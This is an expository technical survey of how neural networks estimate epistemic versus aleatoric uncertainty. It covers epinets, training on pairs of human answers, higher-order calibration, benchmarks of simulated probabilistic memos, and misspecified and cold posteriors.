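Prior functions improve an ensemble's joint predictions, but each added member still requires more computation. Osband and colleagues proposed a design that needs less, in which one network can replace a large ensemble. An epistemic neural network takes a random index z along with the input x, so it computes f(x, z) instead of the usual f(x). The developer fixes the distribution of z in advance. Each value of z gives a complete predictor, with its own probabilities for every input.

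Joint predictions work as they do in an ensemble, with values of z in place of members:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z)]

Suppose z is equally likely to be positive or negative. If a network gives "rabbit" probability 1 when z is positive and "duck" probability 1 when z is negative, it predicts that two people will give the same input the same label. If it gives each label probability 1/2 for every z, it predicts that the two people's labels will be independent. Variation with z therefore represents epistemic uncertainty, and the spread that remains at a fixed z represents aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble is a special case in which z is a whole number that selects a member.

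A Bayesian neural network consists of a base network and a probability distribution over its parameters. It is a special case of an epistemic neural network, since z can determine which parameters to use. Osband and colleagues prove that some epistemic networks can't be expressed as Bayesian ones, using a base network that can represent only straight lines through the origin, θx. An epistemic network can compute θx + bz, whose value at x = 0 changes with z. Since θx is always zero at that point, no distribution over θ gives the same predictions. The proof depends on keeping the base network fixed, because if z were counted as a parameter of a larger network, the model would be Bayesian. In practice, epistemic networks let a developer represent uncertainty about a large network's predictions without a distribution over its millions of parameters.

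### The parts of an epinet

The epinet is a small network that makes an existing network epistemic:

f(x, z) = base network(x) + learnable part(features, z) + prior network(x, features, z)

The base network is an ordinary classifier, often one that is already trained. It gives each label a score that doesn't depend on z, a vector of random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. The epinet takes z and the base network's features, usually the activations of its last hidden layer, and outputs an adjustment to each label's score. The combined network then converts the adjusted scores into probabilities.

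The learnable part outputs one number for each pairing of a label with a component of z. Multiplying each number by its component of z and summing over the components gives one adjustment per label. The adjustments start close to zero and change with training. The prior network also makes adjustments, but its weights are random and never change. It may use the features, the original input or both.

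A stop-gradient between the base network's features and the epinet treats the features as constants during training, so the epinet's errors do not change the weights that produce them, as they normally would. Osband and colleagues found that this made good performance on new data more reliable. A developer can also freeze the base network and train only the epinet. Because only the epinet depends on z, running the model on one input with a thousand values of z takes one pass through the base network and a thousand through the much smaller epinet.

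### How an ordinary loss produces joint predictions

Training uses the ordinary log-loss on one label at a time, averaged over several random values of z. Good joint predictions arise even though this loss doesn't directly reward them because, as in an ensemble with prior functions, training cancels the random differences between predictions for different values of z only where there are data.

Take the drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck, and suppose for simplicity that z is either 1 or −1. The numbers below are the score for "rabbit" minus the score for "duck", so a total of 0 means a 50% probability of "rabbit" and a total of 2 means 88%.

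| Stage | Base | Learnable | Prior | P("rabbit") at z = 1 and z = −1 | Chance that two labels match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 2z | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.79 |
| After many labels, evenly split | 0 | −2z | 2z | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After many labels, all "rabbit" | 4 | −2z | 2z | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.96 |

When the labels are evenly split, each of the two predictors minimizes its loss by predicting 50%, so the learnable part has to cancel the prior network. Training leaves the marginal prediction unchanged, but the network now treats the labels as independent. When all the labels are "rabbit", both predictors become confident.

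The learnable part also cancels the prior network for drawings with similar features, but the predictors should still disagree about drawings unlike any in the training data. How far the cancellation should extend depends on how well people's responses to one drawing predict their responses to another. The architecture has a built-in assumption about this, which may be wrong.

### The linear-Gaussian theorem and noisy labels

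Osband and colleagues prove that this kind of training can recover an exact posterior in a simple case. The response is a weighted sum of the input's features plus Gaussian noise, and the true weights themselves come from a Gaussian distribution. All parts of the epinet are linear too. Training minimises the squared error, with a penalty on large weights, after shifting each response by a random amount that depends on z:

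shifted response = yᵢ + σ(cᵢ · z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and cᵢ is a random unit vector assigned to example i and fixed throughout training. As the number of components in z grows, the distribution of the epinet's predictors converges to the exact posterior.

The epinet needs the shifts to estimate variance correctly, because they represent how noisy observations could have come out differently. Suppose an imitator estimates a person's average time on a task from nine observations, and both the noise and the prior uncertainty about the average have a variance of 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. With the shifts, the epinet's variance approaches this value. Without them, every predictor fits the same nine numbers, so the variance falls to 1/(9 + 1)² = 0.01, a tenth of what it should be.

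The theorem also requires the developer to know the noise and prior variances, set the weight penalty to match them, and find the exact minimum of the loss. Osband and colleagues describe the theorem as a "sanity check", and it does not cover deep networks or classification.

For classification, "Epistemic Neural Networks" suggests randomly omitting each example for some values of the epistemic index z, so that different predictors learn from different subsets of the data. This form of bootstrapping can help when some inputs have noisier labels than others. The paper's main experiments used the ordinary log-loss without bootstrapping. That may be adequate for image benchmarks, where the label for a given image varies little, but an epinet trained without bootstrapping on the choices of a demonstrator who deliberately varies them could become confident too early.

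### Results on artificial data and ImageNet

On the Neural Testbed, which uses artificial data with known probabilities, the epinet made better joint predictions than an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks, though it was less than twice the size of one member. Its marginal predictions were about as good as those of other methods. In this version, z had eight components, and the prior network combined eight networks, each with five units per hidden layer.

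The larger test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Osband and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, then froze them and added an epinet to each. The index had 30 components, and the learnable part had one hidden layer of 50 units. The prior network combined a random network of the same shape with 30 small random networks that took the image itself as input. Training the epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the ResNet.

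They compared the result with ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 separately trained ResNet-50 models. Adding an epinet barely changed a ResNet's classification error or marginal log-loss, but lowered its joint log-loss well below that of the 100-member ensemble. The ResNet and epinet together had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. Even with 1,000 values of z per prediction, the epinet used less than half of the computation. Results were similar on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets.

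These results are strong evidence that epinets are efficient, but weaker evidence that they separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The joint test uses one recorded label for every copy of an image, which favours predictors that treat all uncertainty as epistemic. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1, which makes each predictor more confident, also greatly improved the joint loss. The rival single-model method that came closest to the 100-member ensemble was designed to represent label noise, which is aleatoric. Osband and colleagues note that this method's formula can be written as a type of epinet.

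### Unfamiliar and misleading images

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, tested the same trained epinets on images unlike the training data. They used ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50; ImageNet-O, photographs of things outside the 1,000 labels; and ImageNet-C, photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

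On ImageNet-A, the epinet's joint loss was much lower than that of the ResNets and ensembles, but its accuracy was below 10%. On ImageNet-C, its joint loss was again much lower, while its classification error was about the same as the ResNet's. On ImageNet-O, where the task was to distinguish unfamiliar photographs from ordinary ones, the epinet did little better than chance. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident about the unfamiliar ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets are "far from the complete solution" and probably need a stronger prior for such inputs.

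The ImageNet-O test ranked photographs by the probability of the most likely label, averaged over z. This score mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the test did not use the epinet's epistemic estimate directly. Variation across z might have been a better signal. Still, if an imitator used this epinet in an unfamiliar situation, low confidence would not reliably trigger a request for help.

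### Choosing actions

In the Neural Testbed experiments with 1,000 actions, the methods chose actions by Thompson sampling, which acts on one plausible network at a time. With an epinet, the system draws one value of z and takes the action that looks best under the predictor that z gives. It therefore sometimes tries an uncertain action, but stops trying one that looks bad under every value of z.

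*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tests the epinet on a version of this problem with 100 features per action. The epinet lost less reward than the other methods, including large ensembles that needed far more computation. Across methods and random seeds, performance on this problem had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions on the Neural Testbed and −0.01 with the quality of marginal predictions.

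The pattern also appeared in a set of reinforcement-learning tasks where actions have delayed consequences. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large versions of the hardest exploration tasks. Ordinary ensembles and dropout behaved much like a single network. The epinet handled changes in reward size less well than other methods. The researchers link this to its sensitivity to the scale of the prior network.

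### From fine-tuning to human feedback

The first language-model experiments used BERT, which has just over 100 million parameters and was already small at the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) trained it on eight text-classification tasks. At each step, the system examined 40 examples without using their labels, then trained on the four with the highest uncertainty scores.

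When the score was variance across z, the system needed half as many labels, on average, to match ordinary training on all the data. Mutual information worked equally well. Entropy did worse, because it is also high for examples that stay ambiguous however much the model learns. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training on examples chosen by entropy levelled off early and never matched ordinary training on the full data. Osband and colleagues attribute this to the selection of noisy examples.

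An epinet trained on randomly selected examples did much worse, so the benefit came from choosing what to label and not just from the extra network. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, although earlier work by Gleave and Irving had found ensembles ineffective for language models. The epinet's main advantage over them was that it required less computation. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses the same architecture to choose which examples to label in languages with little data.

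Later work applied epistemic networks to reward models, which predict which of two responses a human rater will prefer. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built such a reward model on frozen features from Gemini Nano, a small language model. For each prompt, the language model generated 100 candidate responses, and the system chose two for a rater to compare. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, simulated the rater.

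One method chose the pair whose predicted preference varied most with z, which skips pairs predicted to be 50/50 for every z. Dwaracherla and colleagues warn that this method can waste questions on responses already known to be poor. They got better results by drawing two values of z and comparing the responses that scored highest under each. This also needed far fewer comparisons than the best method they tried that didn't use uncertainty estimates.

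*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which used a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. The reward model is an epistemic neural network but not an epinet. Its index selects one of 100 pairs of small networks, each made up of a trainable network and a fixed random prior. Together, the pairs add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The system generates 16 responses to each prompt and gets feedback on the two responses with the highest variance in predicted preference between them. Unlike the 2024 system, it also updates the language model as feedback arrives.

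With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction in comparisons at a million comparisons, but they have not tested this. The uncertainty estimates explain only part of the measured tenfold reduction, because the conventional method also collects all its feedback before updating the language model. A version of their system that updates as it goes, but has no uncertainty estimates, also did much better than that method. The rater was again simulated, and the study mainly measured how often it preferred the new model's responses, not how accurate the uncertainty estimates were.

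Among the pairs for a question about sentiment, the system had the least to learn from comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", and the most from comparing "positive" with "Neutral." These examples predate any feedback, when all the disagreement came from random networks applied to the language model's features. The features already placed answers with similar meanings close together, so even random networks could identify a pair worth asking about.

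These reward models represent uncertainty about what a rater prefers, not about the next word a person would write. Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty about the language model itself as future work.

### The prior's scale and the frozen features

For an input unlike anything in the training data, an epinet's epistemic uncertainty depends heavily on the scale the developer chooses for the prior network's output. In the example where z is 1 or −1, the predicted probability that two labels match is 53% with a prior of 0.5z, 79% with 2z, and 99% with 5z. The marginal prediction is 50/50 in all three cases, so marginal log-loss on that input cannot show which scale is right.

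On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues found that joint predictions got worse if the scale was too small or too large. They roughly adjusted it for the amount of data and label noise in each setting. On ImageNet, a scale of 1 worked well, but performance fell quickly at much larger values. For the reinforcement-learning tasks, they set the scale from 100 steps of random actions. In *E-PINNS*, Nair, Jacob and colleagues (2025) simply used 1 when they added epinets to networks that solve physical equations. Their uncertainty ranges covered the true solutions about as often as those of a Bayesian method that needs much more computation. This shows that a default can work, but not that it is a safe choice for a human demonstrator.

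A developer could choose the scale that gives the lowest joint log-loss on held-out data, provided the data include several independent responses to the same input, not copies of one recorded response.

Frozen features create a different problem, because the learnable part cannot use information that the base network has discarded. Suppose the input for the person who picks A on rainy days and B on dry days includes the weather, but the base network's features don't. The learnable part cannot distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so if the person picks A half the time, it learns to predict 50/50 for every z. The epinet would then treat the person's choices as random, although retraining the base network could make them predictable.

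If the prior network still has access to the weather, its outputs may differ between rainy and dry days in ways the learnable part cannot cancel. Some disagreement would then remain however many answers were collected, as long as the features stayed frozen. Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this problem by updating the features through the reward model's main prediction, but not through the networks that measure uncertainty. Such a system could learn to use the weather, but only if training the main prediction led it to do so.

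## Training on repeated human answers to the same input

Developers who can collect two answers to the same question can estimate the gap between prediction and truth from those answers, without relying on a random prior whose scale they have to choose.

Suppose an imitator gives A a probability p of 0.5 for a group of people it cannot tell apart. Let y be 1 if a person picks A and 0 if they pick B. With one choice per person, the squared distance (y − p)² is 0.25 whichever option comes up. It is therefore the same for a group that chooses at random and for a group in which half always pick A and half always pick B. With two choices per person, a developer can multiply the two distances:

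(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

The product is always 0.25 for someone who always picks the same option. If someone picks at random, it is 0.25 when the two choices match and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages to zero. In general, if the two choices are independent, the product averages to (p* − p)², the squared error of the prediction.

Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Barber that applies to any method that builds 95% confidence intervals for p* from one yes-or-no answer per input and assumes nothing about p*. The intervals must also contain a new answer to the same input, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If the answer is a fair coin flip, the interval must therefore run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. Ensembles and epinets trained on single answers can give narrower ranges only by making assumptions about p* that may be wrong.

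### Predicting one answer from another

Johnson and colleagues train a network on an input together with two independent answers to it. The network predicts the first answer from the input, then the second from the input and the first answer, and the loss is the ordinary log-loss on both. They compare the network to a student who can copy from someone else's exam, since a student who already knows the answer gains nothing by looking. They call the use of the first answer "cheating" and measure it by how far the prediction shifts:

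variance(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the predicted probability that the first answer is y, and p(y | y) is the predicted probability that the second answer is y when the first one was. Once the network is trained, the developer can feed in y as if a person had given it, without collecting a real first answer, and check how much the probability of y changes.

If the network has learned that a coin is fair, seeing heads does not change its predicted probability of a second heads, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If the coin always lands the same way but the network cannot predict which, seeing heads makes a second heads certain, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

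The formula works because p(y) × p(y | y) is the predicted probability that both answers are y. As with the rabbit-or-duck labels, subtracting the square of the average probability leaves a variance, here the variance of p*(y) across the inputs that the network treats alike.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs of answers exactly when its predictions for single answers are second-order calibrated. This means that, among inputs the network does not distinguish, the predicted probability equals the average of p*, and the stated variance equals the average squared difference between that prediction and p*. The theorem holds for any p*, even if the network is too small to represent it. But it requires calibration on pairs, which training with log-loss encourages but does not guarantee. A badly calibrated network can produce a meaningless negative "variance".

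### Photographs with fifty labels each

Testing a variance estimate requires a good estimate of p*. Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people sorted each of 10,000 small photographs into one of ten classes. They took the share of people who chose each class as p*. After pretraining on a related dataset, they fine-tuned every method on half of the photographs, drawing two of each photograph's labels at random at each step, and tested on the other half. The rival methods received the same two labels as separate examples.

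They also made a harder version, adding classes to make the labels more variable and scrambling pixels to make the images harder to learn. For a second-order calibrated method, the predicted and actual values in the table would be equal.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, counting all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
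| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP (its last layer approximates a Gaussian process) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble and the epinet underestimated their error on the original photographs by a factor of about four or five. On the harder version, the ensemble's error nearly tripled while its predicted variance stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained SNGP's estimates were close to its actual error on both versions, and it classified the original photographs as accurately as the ordinary SNGP (94.9%).

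The averages could match because errors cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also compared predicted and actual values within 100 groups of photographs with similar estimates. The average mismatch, summed over the classes, was 0.009 for the pair-trained SNGP, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.056 for the epinet. With 50 labels per photograph, noise in p* adds only about 0.003 to the squared error, which is too little to explain these differences.

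The comparison somewhat disadvantages the epinet. Johnson and colleagues tuned every method for the likelihood of its predictions. They deliberately did not tune for variance estimates, because developers with only one label per input could not do so. A developer who had pairs of labels could also use them to choose the scale of an epinet's prior. The networks trained on pairs sometimes overfitted this small dataset and produced negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage negative values.

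### Statements about the digits of π

For a language model the variance is an awkward measure, because any particular sentence has a tiny probability and therefore a tiny variance. Johnson and colleagues use a ratio instead:

confidence(y) = p(y) / p(y | y)

If the model is calibrated on pairs, confidence lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that showing the model the answer first would not raise the probability it assigns to that answer. Johnson and colleagues prove that the share of the model's responses that people would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. They call these responses statistical hallucinations, a term that covers unsafe actions as well as false statements.

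The bound was tested on a model with 19 million parameters, trained to describe digits of π. The training answers were true statements in varied forms, such as the digit itself, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. It had learned that digit 236 is an 8, and its confidence in "That is 8" was 0.99. It had not learned digit 2506. When it was shown "Sure, that's six" as a first answer, it became about four times as likely to give that answer second, so its confidence in it was 0.25. Its confidence in "That's an even number" was 0.53.

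If a true statement is equally likely for every digit it fits, the ideal confidence is the chance that the statement is true. For an unknown digit, that chance is 0.5 for "even" and 0.1 for "six". The model was therefore nearly right about "even", but it was too confident about "six" unless it had partly learned the digit. Across 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was usually slightly below the bound. Filtering by confidence left no more false statements than filtering by the answer's probability or by how many sampled answers shared its meaning.

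The exceptions were extreme. For digit 236, the model occasionally produced "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", which is false because "eight" has five. This was an unlikely first answer and a far less likely second one, so its confidence was about 15,000. A filter that rejected only low-confidence answers would have kept it, so Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting answers whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction. Their theorem does not cover this practical fix, since a calibrated model's confidence would never exceed 1.

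On more realistic requests, the model might also be unsure how people usually word their answers. Seeing one answer would then reveal the style as well as the facts, so confidence would be low even for many true statements.

### Paths across a frozen lake

Frozen Lake is a small grid world in which an expert walks to a goal and may take a shortcut across the ice. One random patch of ice is unsafe in each episode. The expert always knows where the unsafe patch is, but the network imitating the expert sees it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the network that experts often cross, so when the patch was hidden, the network would cross at random and sometimes hit it.

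Johnson and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter network on pairs of expert paths, with the same unsafe patch of ice for both paths in a pair. When the patch is hidden from the network, one expert's route across the ice shows that this part is safe, so the second expert is more likely to take the same route. The network therefore gives its own planned crossing a higher probability after conditioning on it, and the confidence for that crossing is low. A path around the lake is safe wherever the patch is, so the confidence for that path stays near 1.

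Johnson and colleagues rejected any path whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. With the patch visible, the imitator reproduced the experts' varied routes, including crossings. With the patch hidden, it kept only routes around the lake, even though its training data included no expert mistakes. The strict threshold also rejected some safe paths, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

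The result depends on both experts having faced the same patch. If the two paths had come from episodes with different hidden patches, knowing one would not have helped predict the other, and the choice of route would have looked aleatoric. The method treats anything the two answers have in common as something the model could have known. For the person who picks A on rainy days and B on dry ones, two choices from the same day always match, which gives a variance of 0.25, while choices from days with independent weather give zero. Developers can therefore decide which uncertainty counts as reducible by how they collect the pairs, but they can't tell from a high variance what information is missing or whether the imitator could get it.

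### Snapshots of more than two answers

Pairs of answers can be used to estimate the average and variance of p* within a group of inputs, but not its whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stronger standard, higher-order calibration, for models that predict a mixture, which is a set of possible answer distributions with a weight for each. An ensemble already produces a mixture, with one distribution per member. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions p* occur in the predicted proportions. For example, if it predicts an even mixture of "always A" and "always B" for a group of people, half of them must always pick A and the other half must always pick B.

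Under this standard, mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, as intended. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that it equals the average KL divergence of the prediction from p* over inputs with the same mixture. They also prove that the average entropy of the mixture's components equals the average entropy of p* over those inputs. Neither equality is guaranteed for an ordinary ensemble.

No developer can check higher-order calibration directly, since p* is never visible. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore use snapshots, which are sets of k independent answers to the same input, and check whether the model predicts how often each combination of answers occurs. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the pair calibration of Johnson and colleagues. As k grows, it approaches the full standard:

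higher-order error ≤ snapshot error + L / (2√k)

L is the number of possible answers, and both errors measure the distance between the predicted and true mixtures. With two options, the extra term corresponds to an error of at most 35 percentage points in the probability of A for pairs of answers, and 5 points for snapshots of 100. With ten options, making the extra term as small as it is for two-option snapshots of 100 would take 2,500 answers per input. These are worst cases, but they show why collecting enough answers to estimate the full mixture is rarely practical.

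Snapshots of k answers determine the averages of p*, p*² and so on up to the k-th power. Pairs are therefore enough to split uncertainty by variance, where the aleatoric part is the average of p*(1 − p*). Splitting it by entropy can require more answers. Suppose people choose between A and B. In one group, half the people pick A 25% of the time and the other half pick it 75% of the time. In a second group, three quarters pick A 50% of the time, one eighth always pick A and one eighth always pick B. Two choices by the same person match 62.5% of the time in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.562 nats in the first and 0.520 in the second. Three choices per person still can't distinguish the groups, but four can, because all four match 32% of the time in the first group and 34% in the second.

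Developers can train on snapshots directly or use them to adjust an existing model. In the second case, they group the inputs that receive the same prediction, collect snapshots for a sample of each group, and use the observed proportions as the predicted mixture. With two options and ten answers per input, Ahdritz and colleagues' bound requires about 2,100 inputs per group to get within 5 percentage points with 95% probability. With ten options, it requires millions. Ahdritz and colleagues also report that their methods produced useful decompositions in image classification.

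### Simulated cases with exact probabilities

Even 50 human labels give only an estimate of p*. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by simulating cases for which one can calculate p* exactly. Each case is a short memo about a submitted paper, a company's debts or an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. A program draws the underlying facts at random, a fixed rule determines the outcome, and the memo leaves out some of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of all the situations that fit the memo gives the exact probability of each outcome.

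For example, the AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by writing it at a fixed position in an otherwise random file name. If the memo gives the secret letter and that letter appears at the fixed position, the probability of a leak is 26/27, or 96.3%, because a random letter would match 1 time in 26. If the memo only narrows the secret to a range of four letters and the letter at that position falls in the range, the probability is 26/30, or 86.7%, because a random letter would fall in the range 4 times in 26.

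Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and asked for probabilities on new cases. Eight of the models were ordinary language models, and the other eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence from the truth on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on debts and leaks. Ten of the fourteen best combinations of price and accuracy were from decision models.

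More examples did not always reduce the error. On the paper memos, going from no examples to 50 lowered the KL divergence of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Each model gave one probability per case, so the benchmark measures the size of the models' errors, but not whether the models could have identified which of their probabilities were unreliable.

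Dai and colleagues tested that second ability in a separate experiment with snapshots. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 memos, sorted its predictions into ten bins, and used snapshots from 2,000 further memos to estimate the mixture of true probabilities in each bin. For the debt memos, with two outcomes per memo and the most information hidden, the estimated mixtures were within 0.017 of the true distribution of snapshots, but 0.144 away from the true distribution of p*. Nearly all of this error came from the small size of the snapshots, and it shrank as they increased the number of outcomes per memo to 50. They did not show that the snapshots brought the classifier closer to the true mixture than before.

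A group of fair coins shows where the error comes from. If each coin is tossed twice, its share of heads is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Someone who took these shares as the coins' true biases would conclude that half the coins always land the same way. Johnson and colleagues' formula uses the same tosses but gives the correct variance of zero for the biases, because the first toss does not help predict the second. Small snapshots can therefore estimate the variance well even when they describe the whole mixture poorly.

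### What a second answer costs

With a fixed number of answers, collecting two per input halves the number of inputs. The CIFAR-10H comparison doesn't measure the effect of having fewer inputs, because the rival methods also trained on two labels per photograph rather than one label each for twice as many photographs. Adding snapshots to an existing model requires fewer repeated answers, since the developer can train on single answers and collect repeats only for a sample of inputs.

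Repeated answers to the same input are easy to get from crowd workers, or from a large language model used to train a smaller one. Ahdritz and colleagues note that they are impossible to get for some other data, such as a health outcome that happens once per patient.

Second answers are useful only if they are independent of the first, given the input. If people remember and repeat a random choice, as in the rabbit-or-duck example, the estimated variance is 0.25, as though their answers were fully predictable. If the travel agent picks between two kinds of restaurant but never sends a client to the same kind twice in a row, p(y | y) is zero and the estimated variance is −0.25. A long gap between the questions may reduce repetition from memory, but not deliberate variety. A model imitating her choices would need the client's previous restaurant in its input.

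Asking two different people avoids both problems, but it changes what the model learns to imitate. In the clinic where 70% of the doctors always prescribe one drug and 30% always prescribe another, two randomly chosen doctors answer independently, so a model that has learned the 70/30 split has an epistemic variance of zero. If the same doctor answers twice, the answers always match, and the epistemic variance is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21. Asking two doctors is therefore suitable if the model should imitate the clinic as a whole, and asking the same doctor twice is suitable if it should imitate whichever doctor is on duty.

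### Guarantees for groups of inputs

Second-order calibration describes groups of inputs that receive the same prediction from the model. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coins. Of these, 95 are fair, two or three always land on heads, and the rest always land on tails. The correct variance for the probability of heads is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, which suggests a typical error of about 11 percentage points, but the prediction is exactly right for the 95 fair coins and off by 50 points for the other five.

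Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a model calibrated on pairs, at least 95% of inputs have a true probability within √(variance / 0.05) of the prediction. For these coins, that range is 50 points either way, which rules out no probability. A variance of 0.0005 would narrow it to 10 points either way. The bound still holds if the developer looks only at inputs where the model's variance is low, so it applies to an imitator that acts alone on those inputs and asks for help on the rest.

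For yes-or-no answers, Johnson and colleagues also give a version that does not require calibration. The developer multiplies the two errors for each pair of answers in a held-out set, divides by the model's estimated variance, and averages the results. If the average is 4, the estimated variance is too small by about a factor of four, and the ranges must be twice as wide. The developer must also allow for chance in the held-out sample and set a minimum variance so that tiny estimates don't dominate the average. Their main illustration used a million held-out pairs.

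This version is weaker because it covers inputs drawn at random from the same source as the held-out pairs, and the exceptions may be concentrated among the inputs where the model is most confident. An imitator that acted alone on exactly those inputs could then be wrong more often than the stated rate. Developers can reduce this risk by dividing the model's outputs into bins in advance and checking each bin separately, but this requires more pairs.

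Neither version handles unfamiliar inputs. When Johnson and colleagues trained a network on pairs from a simple artificial function, its variance estimates were accurate where data were plentiful but too low outside the range of the data. They suggest combining pair training with a method designed for unfamiliar inputs, such as SNGP, but they tested that combination only on photographs similar to the training photographs.

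## Confident posteriors over the wrong model

Developers who have only one answer per input usually have to rely on a posterior, or on an ensemble that approximates one. The weights in a posterior always sum to one, so even under misspecification, when no model under consideration matches the true distribution, most of the weight still goes to whichever model fits the data best. The spread of a posterior therefore measures uncertainty about which model is best, but not about whether that model is close to the true distribution.

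Suppose a person picks A 90% of the time at work and 10% of the time at home, and makes equally many choices in each place. The imitator's input records the place, but each of its models ignores it and assigns A the same probability on every occasion. The imitator starts with a uniform prior over that probability, then updates on 10,000 choices, half of them A. The resulting posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005. In both places the true probability is 0.4 away from the mean, or 80 standard deviations.

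Small differences in fit add up, as in the training of an ensemble. After 10,000 choices, a model that gives A a probability of 52% has only about 1/3,000 of the 50% model's weight. The 90% and 10% models do much worse, because each is badly wrong in one of the two places. A million choices would shrink the posterior standard deviation to 0.0005 but leave the error in the predicted probability at 0.4.

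The mutual information is about 0.00005 nats, while the KL divergence in each place is 0.368 nats, over 7,000 times as large. The imitator would class nearly all its uncertainty as aleatoric and never ask for help. (If it could not see the place at all, whether the error counted as epistemic would depend on the definition.)

More flexible methods can fail in the same way. Johnson and colleagues trained several on a large number of yes-or-no answers from an artificial function that mixes slow and rapid variation. An ensemble and a Gaussian process both became confident and wrong in one region, because their assumptions excluded the true function. An evidential network made the opposite mistake, assigning high uncertainty to a region it fitted well.

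### Tempered posteriors

One sign that something is wrong with the posteriors of real networks is that they can predict better after a deliberate distortion. Let θ stand for a network's parameters and p(θ) for their weight in the prior, before any data. The posterior depends on the energy

U(θ) = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − ln p(θ)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The ordinary posterior is proportional to exp(−U(θ)). A tempered posterior divides the energy by a temperature T:

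tempered posterior ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. When T is below 1, it is a cold posterior, which counts every training example 1/T times and sharpens the prior to match. With T = 0.1, the 10,000 choices count as 100,000, and the standard deviation falls from 0.005 to 0.0016. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the parameters with the lowest energy. This temperature changes the posterior probability of whole networks, unlike temperature scaling, which changes one network's output probabilities.

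If the data really come from the assumed model and prior, a posterior temperature of T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. The cold posterior effect, in which a lower temperature predicts better, therefore points to a fault in the prior, in the likelihood (the probability that a network assigns to the data), or in the calculation of the posterior.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, showed that cold posteriors, those with a temperature T below 1, can predict better than the posterior at T = 1. They sampled networks by adding noise to ordinary training steps, then averaged the predictions. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the posterior at T = 1 had an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the usual way. Accuracy rose markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat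 the single network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors, two of them by accident.

They ran two checks for a faulty sampler. On artificial data drawn from the prior of a small network, their method did best at T = 1, as it should. They also estimated how well the photograph classifier would do with infinitely many sampled networks, and lower temperatures still did better than T = 1.

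### A more exact posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact sampler that needs far more computation. It simulates a particle sliding over the energy surface and rejects some moves to correct for errors in the simulation. Every step uses all the training data. If the sampler runs for long enough, it draws from the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 specialised processors, with about 70,000 steps per sampled network. The 720 networks they kept for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

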